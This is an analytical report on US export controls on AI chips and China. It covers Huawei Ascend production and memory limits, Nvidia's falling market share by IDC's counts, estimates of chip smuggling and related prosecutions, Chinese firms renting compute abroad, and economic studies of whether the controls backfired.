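On 12 June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei cards shipped in China in 2025. Just over 300,000 shipped in the first half, so Huawei had probably already passed 200,000 when Kessler spoke.

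Kessler may have estimated only what Chinese factories could make without the TSMC dies in storage, since *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as estimating "production capacity". Another 600,000 chips made with those dies would bring the total close to IDC's count. Even if all of them were 910Cs, which have two dies each, they would need only 1.2 million of the 2.9 million TSMC dies. There would also have been enough stored HBM. However, Patel and colleagues called the figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark". They thought SMIC alone would make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs.

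Each 910C contains two dies, so confusion between dies and chips could explain part of the gap. But even if Kessler's 200,000 were all 910Cs, they would contain 400,000 dies, only half of IDC's count. IDC also probably counted finished cards rather than dies, because its total is very close to the 805,000 Ascends that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2025. Those Ascends would contain about 1.46 million dies.

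IDC may also have counted weaker Huawei cards that Kessler left out. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecast that Chinese vendors would ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, up 136%, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese cards in 2025, so hundreds of thousands may not have been high-end. A Bloomberg report summarised in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* implies that Huawei made about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, less than half of the 653,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast.

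Kessler's figure was almost certainly too low as an estimate of what Huawei would ship. Even Bloomberg's number, which covers only one model, is higher. The evidence for about 800,000 is reasonably good but weaker than it looks, because Epoch AI, which also arrives at 800,000, relies on some of the same supply data as SemiAnalysis, so the two estimates are not independent. For 2024, SemiAnalysis estimated 550,000 Chinese chips and later revised Huawei's total to 507,000, while the Chinese magazine Caijing put Huawei's total at 300,000. Most industry insiders in China did not believe the higher estimate, according to ChinaTalk.

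Kessler had some reason to prefer a low number, since his agency runs the controls. But he also told Congress that China was catching up quickly and that the estimate should not give lawmakers a false sense of security.

### Output after the stockpile

The HBM control was expected to have a greater effect in 2026, as the stored memory ran out. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used about 7.6 million of them, including those lost in faulty packages. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs.

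Forecasts of Huawei's output in 2026 differ widely:

| Source | Date | Huawei's output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | about 300,000, without smuggled memory |
| Bloomberg, as reported by IEEE ComSoc | 2025 | about 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascends |
| DIGITIMES | April 2026 | more than 1.06 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million |

The lowest forecast has already proved wrong, because IDC counted 572,000 Huawei cards in the first half of 2026. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to depend on HBM, and thought slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. But Epoch AI estimates that half of the 2026 output will be the Ascend 950PR, which it thinks uses slower memory, similar to that in phones and laptops. Huawei calls this memory its own form of HBM, but a picture of the chip suggests that it sits too far from the processor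 to be HBM. Epoch AI estimates that another 430,000 chips will be 910Cs using stockpiled or smuggled memory, and that only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM.

The control on HBM has therefore worsened Huawei's chips more than it has reduced their number. IDC's unit counts do not show this difference.

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) probably also reduced the number of Ascend chips Huawei made. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough HBM for all its dies, Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025, 370,000 more than they forecast. If each extra Ascend had replaced an Nvidia card, Nvidia's share in 2025 would have been about 46% instead of 55%. If Chinese companies had bought the extra Ascends in addition to the Nvidia cards, it would have been about 50%. The same calculation gives more than 5 million Ascends for 2026, but it assumes that SMIC would devote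 all its advanced capacity to them, which is hard to believe.

Chinese buyers would probably have bought more Ascend chips if more had been available. Liang reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (August 2026) that the chip had sold out and that domestic chips still couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's entire 2026 output will have the computing power of 880,000 H100s. The AI chips that BIS approved for Chinese buyers over six months would have about the same computing power if they were all H200s.

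Other Chinese companies can't easily fill the gap, because they need the same wafers and memory. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that Cambricon competes with Huawei for SMIC's capacity. Cambricon had 5% of the market IDC tracks in the first half of the year, or about 100,000 cards, so it would have to ship four times as many in the second half to reach its target of 500,000.

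Analysts also disagree about which shortage matters most. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC would have enough capacity by the end of 2025, leaving memory as the bottleneck. DIGITIMES lists both low yields and unstable memory supply as constraints. Both views could be right, since a foundry can make enough working dies for the available memory even if most of the dies it produces are defective.

### How the Ascends compare with the H20

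On paper, Huawei's accelerators are much faster at arithmetic than the H20, but none that was on sale by mid-2026 matches its memory bandwidth. The table uses approximate peak figures:

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s |
| Ascend 910B | 5,120 | 64 GB | 1,600 GB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 12,480 | 128 GB | 3,200 GB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 128 GB | 1,600 GB/s |
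| Ascend 950DT (due in late 2026) | 8,000 | 144 GB | 4,000 GB/s |

Much of the 910C's advantage over the 910B comes from its second die. It joins two 910B processors in one package, as TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) reported. The 950PR is newer than the 910C but slower at arithmetic, with half the memory bandwidth. Huawei designed it mainly to process questions, for which memory bandwidth matters less. The 950DT, designed to generate the answers, has the same processor with faster memory.

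A chatbot with few users would run fastest on the H20. Reading the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, takes 17.5 milliseconds on the H20, 22 on the 910C and 44 on the 950PR. The model doesn't fit on a single 910B. When 200 users share each pass, the H20 is the slowest of the three at 95 milliseconds, compared with 44 for the 950PR and about 36 for the 910C.

The 910C's real performance is harder to establish. TrendForce (2025) repeats a report that it reaches 60% of the H100's performance and does well at inference, while Notebookcheck puts it at about half. On paper, it has 79% of the H100's arithmetic speed and 96% of its memory bandwidth, so buyers may be getting noticeably less than those figures suggest. These reports don't compare the 910C directly with the H20, but even at half the H100's speed, it would beat the H20 at jobs that depend on arithmetic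 speed.

Software probably explains part of the shortfall. CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA platform, is much less mature. Epoch AI cites a test in which two programs for running AI models produced 1,920 and 9,228 pieces of text per second per chip on identical Nvidia hardware. A good chip with poor software can therefore easily perform worse than a weaker chip with better software. Patel and colleagues considered the H20's software far better than the 910C's and thought the two chips were arguably comparable overall.

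Training demands more of the software. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. This is stronger evidence about Huawei's software than about the H20, because DeepSeek also had Nvidia chips faster than the H20.

A Chinese company could sensibly prefer the H20 even though the 910C has five times its arithmetic speed. Rewriting the company's programs for Ascend chips would occupy engineers who could be improving its models. Unlike the 910C, the H20 also directly handles 8-bit floating-point numbers, a common format for running models. The 910C could still be the better choice for a company that mainly processes long documents or serves many users at once, if its engineers can get the software to work.

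Huawei has tried to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips over a fast network, while Nvidia's standard H20 server links eight. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei competes best, but these systems use more power and need software that keeps the heaviest data traffic between nearby chips.

US policy may also be helping Huawei close the software gap. Shortages of Nvidia chips push Chinese developers to use Huawei's Ascend chips, and they find faults that Huawei can fix. The Ascend 950 also supports a programming style closer to CUDA's.

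## Nvidia chips in China outside Nvidia's reported sales

IDC's figures imply that about 1 million Nvidia cards went to China in the second half of 2025, when Nvidia sold only a few thousand H20s there under licence. It is unclear which products these were. IDC did not break down its count for early 2026 either, or say whether it included banned Blackwell chips, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34%* (2026). But it is possible to estimate roughly how many cards each source could have supplied:

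| Possible source | Estimate for July to December 2025 | Could it fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| H20s still held by distributors and server makers | at most about 370,000 | no |
| Weaker data centre cards and workstation cards | about 700,000, including any gaming cards | most of it |
| Gaming cards placed in servers | no reliable figure | unknown |
| Smuggled chips | about 140,000 | no |
| A change in IDC's method | perhaps 300,000 | part of it |

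### Testing the possible sources

According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s in China before the April 2025 restriction. To supply the missing million, distributors and server makers would have needed to still have two-thirds of these in stock at the end of June, even though customers had been rushing to buy them. A generous upper limit for that stock is the roughly 370,000 H20s that Nvidia delivered in the last ten weeks before the restriction. IDC counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards for all of 2025, so even if these included every H20 ever sold in China, 700,000 would have been other Nvidia cards.

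IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia cards in China in the first half of 2026, although Nvidia sold hardly any H20s or H200s there in those six months. If Nvidia sold 1 million of its 1.5 million H20s in 2024, it sold about 500,000 in the first half of 2025, which leaves about 700,000 of the 1.21 million cards IDC counted in that half-year. The similar numbers suggest that these remaining cards may have been of the same kinds as those counted in 2026.

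Chinese customers therefore seem to have taken about 700,000 other Nvidia cards in each of these half-years. If they did the same in late 2025, only about 300,000 cards remain unexplained, and leftover H20s and smuggled chips could account for many of those.

IDC was probably already counting many weaker cards in 2023. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s over the full year Nvidia could sell them. IDC counted about 450,000 foreign cards in the first half of 2023 alone.

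Which weaker cards these were is less clear. Nvidia could sell the L20 and L2 without a licence, but in August 2026 it was assuming no data centre computing revenue from China, so large sales of either seem unlikely. Workstation cards are more likely, because in 2025 Nvidia reported revenue from them separately from data centre revenue. Chinese internet companies later ordered 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, which shows that large buyers will use such cards for AI. The RTX Pro 6000D probably added little, because within weeks Beijing told large companies to stop buying it.

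Nvidia's revenue also suggests that the cards were cheap. Customers headquartered in China spent $3.0 billion with the company in the quarter to October 2025. At that rate, they would have spent $6 billion in six months, or at most $6,000 for each of a million cards, about half the price of an H20. The true average must be lower because the revenue also covers networking equipment and chips for use abroad, although cards that Chinese customers bought through foreign distributors could raise it somewhat.

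Gaming cards may be part of the 700,000. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* reported that sellers were openly advertising the restricted RTX 5090 on Chinese social media, alongside the H100 and H200. IDC presumably leaves out cards in ordinary gaming computers, so only those in servers would count. There is no good estimate of how many of those there are.

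IDC may also have narrowed its count between its April and October 2026 reports, which would make the figure derived for late 2025 too large. If IDC had dropped 300,000 Nvidia cards from its 2025 count, the true figure for late 2025 would be about 700,000, close to the figure for early 2026. But a narrower count can't explain why IDC still counted 678,000 cards in 2026, when Nvidia was selling almost none of its main chips for China.

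The most likely explanation is therefore that most of the million were ordinary, weaker Nvidia cards. This is an inference from totals, and IDC could confirm or refute it by publishing a breakdown by product.

### How many chips smugglers bring in

Researchers have made several estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | about 140,000 | no figure |
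| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |

The estimates have wide ranges and are not independent. ChinaTalk's estimate and part of Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) both build on work by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists had reported as diverted or missing, about 157,000 by the end of 2025. It then lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that a quarter of all smuggling had been detected, but it considered 10% to 80% plausible. For the second estimate, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles.

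The two approaches gave median estimates of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would match the chips' total 8-bit arithmetic speed). The combined estimate was 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing power.

Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2025. Half of that is 140,000, about a seventh of the unexplained million. Even the top of Epoch AI's range for the whole year would not account for all of it. It is unclear whether IDC counts smuggled chips. If it does not, adding 280,000 would raise Nvidia's share for 2025 from 55% to about 58%.

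Smuggling matters much more for computing power than for the number of cards, because smugglers mostly bring in the best chips. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled in 2025 amounted to 480,000 H100-equivalents. Matching their arithmetic speed would take about 3.2 million H20s, more than twice as many as Nvidia ever sold in China.

The restriction on the H20 probably encouraged smuggling. Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had entered China illegally in the three months after the restriction. The B200 was widely available. Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion amounts to only about 24,000 chips. The Decoder cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek was training models on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips.

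### US prosecutions

The largest US case concerns the server maker Supermicro. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and others with diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers were worth $2.5 billion and contained about 80,000 chips. The indictment alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and suggests that most of the rest did too.

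After learning of the case, ChinaTalk raised its estimate of total chip smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

On 8 December 2026 the Department of Justice announced charges against a further defendant, Shuwei Shao (*Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). CBS News describes him as the head of a Chinese electronics company (*Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that he financed servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, and helped arrange their shipment to China. He faces up to 30 years in prison, according to Scribner (*DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). Liaw is awaiting trial, and the department describes Chang and Shao as fugitives.

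Megaspeed was already under scrutiny. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI assumes that between none and all of the roughly 50,000 missing processors went to China. It counts Megaspeed and the Supermicro case separately, so if the new allegations are true, some chips may be counted twice, which would make its sum of known cases slightly too high.

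The other US cases are far smaller. One involving Hao Global led to a plea deal, and Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s from it as having reached China. Epoch AI also lists about 1,600 H100s in a case against ALX Solutions and 400 older A100s in one involving Janford Realtor. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations behind Epoch AI's total, including those in the Supermicro case, which accounts for about half the chips.

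### Nvidia chips that Chinese companies use abroad

IDC's figures for China count cards by where they are shipped, regardless of who uses them. If a cloud company installs Nvidia chips in Malaysia and rents them all to ByteDance, the figures don't include those chips. They also exclude any chips that a Chinese company owns in another country, and perhaps the H200s that Chinese buyers had to keep outside the mainland.

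Chinese companies need a US licence for advanced chips in their own data centres abroad, but they could generally rent the same chips legally from a foreign owner, as Tom's Hardware explained before the rules changed in November 2026.

In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) reported that ByteDance planned to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. Aolani said it was then operating only about $100 million of hardware, so most of the chips had not yet arrived.

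ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in data centres abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to about 9 million. It starts from the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents held by the main US cloud companies and considers how much of the capacity that American AI developers don't rent could be going to Chinese customers. The top of its range is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a likely value.

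IDC separately estimates that Chinese companies spent $5.23 billion on cloud services for their overseas business in 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, the rent DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, this would pay for only about 300,000 H100s for a year, even if the companies bought no other cloud services. ChinaTalk's estimate may therefore be too high. But it measures the capacity available to Chinese companies, and some of that capacity probably opened late in the year. IDC may also leave out data centres built for a single customer.

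The Carnegie Endowment found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use these chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but the delay matters little as long as the chips are close to one another. Engineers in China only have to send the data and collect the finished model. Training abroad may also help explain how Nvidia kept its lead in training while Chinese vendors took more than half of the domestic market.

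Nvidia's share of cards shipped in China can therefore fall faster than Chinese companies' reliance on Nvidia. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s would have about the same arithmetic speed as 600,000 H20s. If ByteDance had bought that many H20s for use in China in the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share would have been 49% instead of 34%. Renting B200s in Malaysia would add nothing to that share, though ByteDance would depend on Nvidia just as much. The example somewhat exaggerates the effect, because a company that could only buy H20s might have bought fewer or chosen Huawei chips.

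ChinaTalk's estimates show the same difference on a national scale. Chinese-made chips provide about half of the AI computing power installed in China (904,000 of 1.8 million H100-equivalents). Including the chips that Chinese companies use abroad raises the total to 2.8 million and lowers the Chinese-made share to about a third. Most of the rest comes from Nvidia. A separate ChinaTalk analysis, based on how much computing Chinese AI models need, also produced a total of about 2.8 million, though its author warned that both estimates could be wrong.

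The November 2026 US rule could reduce this use of chips abroad. According to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), it takes effect 90 days after its announcement, which would be in mid-February 2027. A data centre that provided Chinese companies with 36,000 B200s would exceed the rule's limit more than a hundred times over. When BIS announced the rule, it did not say how much computing power Chinese companies were renting, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted, so it will be hard to tell how much they lose.

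## How much of the fall the US controls explain

If Nvidia had supplied 95% of the 4 million AI accelerator cards that IDC counted in China in 2025, it would have shipped 3.8 million. It shipped 2.2 million, or 1.6 million fewer. Chinese vendors shipped 1.65 million, close to that shortfall.

The match between Nvidia's lost share and its Chinese rivals' gain doesn't show that the export controls caused the shift. In a market of fixed size, other companies make every sale that Nvidia loses, and AMD sold few cards, so nearly all of those sales went to Chinese companies. The two figures would match whether Washington had barred the chips, Beijing had told companies not to buy them, or buyers had preferred Huawei's.

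The size of the gap is uncertain too. The 95% share is Huang's claim. IDC's earliest figures imply a share of at most 90%, and a 90% share would make the gap 1.4 million cards. Even without controls, Nvidia might not have sold 3.8 million cards. An H100 does almost seven times as much arithmetic as an H20, so buyers free to choose it would have needed fewer cards.

### When the share fell

If US controls were the main cause, Nvidia's share should have fallen after each US step. The table lists IDC's figures, some of them derived, alongside each government's actions.

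| Period | US policy on Nvidia's chips | Chinese policy | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 to first half of 2024 | Stricter rule from October 2023 | City plans favouring Chinese chips | Chinese vendors rose from about 10% to 20% |
| First half of 2024 to full year 2024 | No new limit | Advice to avoid the H20 | Chinese vendors rose from about 20% to 35% |
| 2024 to first half of 2025 | H20 licence requirement from April | Energy standard, loosely enforced | Chinese vendors stayed at about 35% |
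| First to second half of 2025 | H20 licences from August | Campaign against the H20 and RTX Pro 6000D | Nvidia fell from about 64% to 47% |
| Second half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | H200 licences available | H200 imports blocked | Nvidia fell from about 47% to 34% |

The table omits the October 2022 rule because the press has not reported IDC's figures for foreign and Chinese companies' market shares from before the rule. Foreign companies still had about 90% of the market in the first half of 2023, so the rule can't have reduced their share by more than about 10 percentage points by then.

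The doubling of Chinese chipmakers' share by early 2024 fits the US explanation best. It followed the ban on the A800 and H800, and Beijing had done little by then to discourage companies from buying Nvidia chips. The rise later in 2024 fits less well, because Washington added no new limit on Nvidia's chips and H20 sales were growing quickly. It could still be a delayed effect of the 2023 rule. A company that decided in November 2023 to adapt its software to Huawei's chips might not have placed a large order until a year later.

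In the second half of 2025, the US and Chinese governments were both restricting Nvidia's sales, so timing can't separate their effects. But most of the fall in that half-year came from the growth of Nvidia's rivals. If Nvidia had kept its shipments at their early 2025 level, its share would still have fallen by about 11 percentage points, to 52%.

In early 2026, by contrast, most of the 13-point fall in Nvidia's share came from a drop in its own sales. If its shipments had held steady, it would have lost only about 5 points. US policy became more lenient during the same period.

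US restrictions on the B200 and B300 may have kept Nvidia's share low, but they can't explain why it fell between the two periods, because they were already in force a year earlier, when Nvidia had nearly two-thirds of the market. Explanations that mention only US policy often leave this out. For example, *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), by the investment firm AdValorem, attributes the fall to those restrictions.

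### Why buyers chose Chinese chips

There is evidence for each of three reasons a Chinese company might have bought a domestic chip: it couldn't get the Nvidia chip it wanted, the Nvidia chips still on sale were too weak, or officials told it to.

Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer cards in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. The loss of roughly 500,000 H20 sales can account for nearly all of that drop, and sales of Nvidia's weaker cards seem to have held steady. If these estimates are right, Nvidia lost mainly the sales that governments blocked.

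Chinese buyers still wanted Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Chinese AI companies bought 1 million Nvidia GPUs that complied with US rules in a single year. The price of H200 servers on the unofficial market also tripled in the year to October 2026. Few buyers would pay that much if Chinese chips served them equally well.

The weakness of the permitted chips mattered most in early 2024, when Nvidia had to cut the H20's price to compete with Huawei's 910B. But Nvidia sold about a million H20s that year, so many buyers evidently found the chip good enough.

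Pressure from Chinese officials had its clearest effect from August 2025, when Nvidia had licences to sell the H20 but sold very few. Buyers had been rushing to order the same chip a few months earlier, so its quality can't explain the collapse in sales.

Fear of future US controls may also have led companies to choose Chinese chips. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that Chinese companies buy domestic chips partly as a hedge against new controls, and also because of government pressure and the improving quality of Chinese products. CSIS was describing older, simpler chips, but the hedge makes even more sense for accelerators, which the US government had repeatedly restricted at short notice. A company that gives up a chip it can still legally buy because it expects to lose access later is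 responding to US policy, even though no US rule blocked the sale.

Many of the Chinese vendors' sales did not replace Nvidia's, since Nvidia's own shipments more than doubled between early 2023 and 2025. Rui Ma, the founder of Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press in June 2026 that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply, ABC News reported. When chips are scarce, a company may buy Huawei chips in addition to all the Nvidia chips it can get.

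### What Chinese vendors would have sold without the controls

Nvidia could have kept 95% of a 4-million-card market only if all its rivals together had sold no more than 200,000 cards. Chinese vendors sold 1.65 million. Whether Nvidia was ever likely to keep that share depends on how many of those cards the Chinese vendors would have sold without US restrictions on Nvidia.

The table shows Nvidia's 2025 share under different assumptions. In every case, the market stays at 4 million cards, AMD's share stays at 4%, and Nvidia makes every sale the Chinese vendors lose.

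| Chinese vendors' sales without the restrictions | Nvidia's share | Points lost to the restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 (10% of the market, as in early 2023) | 86% | 31 |
| 825,000 (half of actual sales) | 75% | 20 |
| 1.24 million (three-quarters of actual sales) | 65% | 10 |
| 1.65 million (actual sales) | 55% | 0 |

The first row is probably too favourable to Nvidia, because it assumes that Chinese vendors would have gained no market share after early 2023. Alibaba and Baidu alone shipped 381,000 cards of their own design in 2025, nearly the whole 400,000. Large internet companies have good reasons to design their own chips even when they can buy Nvidia's freely, as Google and Amazon do in the United States. They can save money and fit the chips to their own software. Government-backed computing centres would probably also have bought some Chinese chips.

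The last row is just as hard to believe, because it is right only if buyers would have bought as many Ascends even with H100s on sale. Chinese companies preferred Nvidia enough to pay high prices for smuggled chips, and 3DTested's *Nvidia China market share to drastically decrease from 66% to 8%* notes that switching is costly.

The true figure is probably between these extremes. The second row is a reasonable middle estimate, and it would attribute about half of a fall of 35 to 40 points to the US restrictions. But the available data can't rule out a quarter or three-quarters.

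All of these estimates leave out the US controls on Chinese chip production, which worked in Nvidia's favour. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone may have kept Nvidia's 2025 share 5 to 9 points higher than it would otherwise have been. If the United States had restricted neither Nvidia's sales nor Huawei's suppliers, Huawei could have used Taiwanese factories and Korean memory to make more and better chips. The net effect of all the US controls on Nvidia's share was therefore smaller than that of the sales restrictions alone.

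### The fall to 34% after Washington eased its policy

Nvidia could apply for H200 licences under the easier policy from January 2026, yet its share fell further over the next six months. The main obstacle was Beijing's block on imports. If Beijing had let in all the chips that BIS had approved by May, Nvidia's share could have been as high as 54%, so the block may have lowered it by up to 20 percentage points in that half-year.

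US policy still mattered. Washington continued to bar the Blackwell chips that Chinese companies wanted most, and its earlier restrictions had given Beijing a reason to distrust Nvidia and time to build alternatives. According to ABC News, Beijing had already turned to promoting domestic chips by the time Huang won permission to sell the H200. He Hui of the research firm Omdia said that China "now believes in its own self-sufficiency and supply capabilities".

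Lifting the controls would not by itself undo their effects. The US government could license the H200 within weeks, but it could not make Chinese officials trust the supply, and data centres had already installed Ascend chips.

Not all of Beijing's restrictions were consequences of US policy. Chinese leaders wanted domestic chips before 2022, and in 2026 they chose to ration the H200 even though their own companies were short of computing power. Beijing's decisions best explain the fall in Nvidia's share in early 2026, and US policy helps explain those decisions.

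### Studies of how companies replace restricted suppliers

Economists have studied earlier US export controls by comparing affected companies with similar unaffected ones. The studies below help to show whether Chinese suppliers usually gain when American ones have to stop selling, but none of them measures Nvidia's market share.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses a database of supplier relationships to track Chinese companies for three years before and after BIS added them to its restricted lists. The listed companies ended more relationships with US suppliers than unlisted companies did, and formed about 50% to 60% more new ones with Chinese suppliers. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. The Chinese share of their suppliers rose by about a third, and the US share fell by about a quarter. A company with 40 Chinese suppliers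 out of 100 would end up with about 54.

The study is good evidence that Chinese companies replace barred American suppliers with domestic ones. But it counts supplier relationships and does not measure how much each supplier sells or how good its products are. A company that replaced an excellent US chip with a poor Chinese one would look the same as one that found an equally good substitute.

Crosignani and colleagues also found that affected US suppliers lost an average of 2.5% of their stock market value, or $130 billion in total, within about a month of the announcement. The suppliers did not find enough new customers elsewhere in the next three years. Nvidia fared much better because demand for its chips outside China was very strong.

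*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study from the European Commission's research service, compares monthly exports of restricted and unrestricted products from 2017 to August 2024. It estimates that the controls reduced US chip exports to China by about 21%, though the result is only weakly statistically significant. The figure captures little of Nvidia's business, because most of its chips go to China from Taiwan and do not appear in US export data. However, Taiwan was the only other exporter in the study whose chip sales to China fell.

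The finding on chipmaking machines is more relevant to Nvidia's rivals. The other countries studied increased their exports of these machines to China by 66%, with the largest increases from the European Union and Japan. Chinese chipmakers replaced American machines with ones from other countries or stocked up before other governments imposed their own limits. The controls on these machines therefore protected Nvidia less than Washington had intended.

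Researchers have used a 2007 US rule to test whether controls encourage innovation. BIS had proposed restricting 77 categories of goods with military uses in China, then dropped 18. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with those that had imported only the dropped ones. Companies that lost access increased their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted technologies.

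However, a patent does not guarantee a usable product. The affected companies' imports of the restricted goods from all countries fell by 55%, so they did not find enough foreign replacements either. They may have innovated more and still had worse equipment for years.

The strongest evidence of lasting damage to Chinese companies comes from *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), a study by economists at MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government. The economists estimated that adding a company to the Entity List reduced its revenue by 58%, its workforce by 33% and its assets by 36%. Listing had no significant effect on solvency, so most listed companies shrank but survived. The economists could not tell whether some had moved their business to new, unlisted companies, which would make the losses look larger than they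 were.

The studies conflict less than they appear to, because a company that loses American supplies can shrink while the Chinese companies that replace those supplies grow. Huawei is in both positions. US controls limit its access to factories and memory, but they also bring it customers who can't buy Nvidia's best chips. Its accelerator sales still grew quickly, which suggests that the extra demand and government support outweighed the damage in that business.

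In some parts of the chip industry, sales lost by US companies could go to suppliers outside China. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), published by the think tank ITIF, models a complete break in chip trade between the United States and China. It estimates that US companies would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year, of which South Korean companies would gain $21 billion and mainland Chinese companies $9 billion. In accelerators, however, almost all the gain went to Chinese vendors, because no other country had a large supplier ready to replace Nvidia and the US rules also applied to AMD and to nearly all advanced chips made elsewhere.

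### The dispute over whether the controls backfired

Huang argues that the controls created a protected market for Nvidia's rivals. He said in May 2025 that companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's chips would use the "second best", according to Arab News' *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a ‘failure’* (2025). He expected China's AI market to be worth $50 billion in 2026 and, according to 劉, has repeatedly complained that Washington has forced American companies to surrender it to Huawei.

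Chinese vendors' growth from about 10% to 41% of the market in less than three years supports his view, as do the results of Crosignani and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. More sales also give Huawei more money for research. But the $50 billion is a forecast of how large the market could become. Nvidia's revenue from China in its best year before the H20 restriction was $17.1 billion.

Limits on Chinese production also weaken Huang's argument, since a company that already sells every chip it can make can't sell more when a competitor leaves. The controls could still have helped Huawei charge higher prices and invest in future capacity. The backfire would then be a long-term risk that 2025 sales figures can't confirm or rule out.

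Defenders of the controls reply that they wanted to limit China's computing power and that market share was never the goal. They can cite estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips they use abroad, compared with about 16 million for the main US cloud companies. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, stressed the importance of export controls to America's technological and economic position in his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary, said in 2024 that Chinese technology was "years behind" and that the controls were working, according to Liu and colleagues.

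The controls caused only part of the gap in computing power, because American cloud companies also spend far more on data centres than Chinese ones do. Market share also matters to the goal that defenders of the controls have, because the revenue Huawei earns now can pay for more computing power later. If Chinese factories eventually make enough good chips, the controls will have reduced China's computing power for a few years and increased it after that.

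Both sides often cite the same evidence on whether the controls work. According to the think tank CEPA, when Huawei released phones with advanced Chinese-made chips, Beijing presented them as proof that China was overcoming the controls, while US officials cited them as proof that the controls worked.

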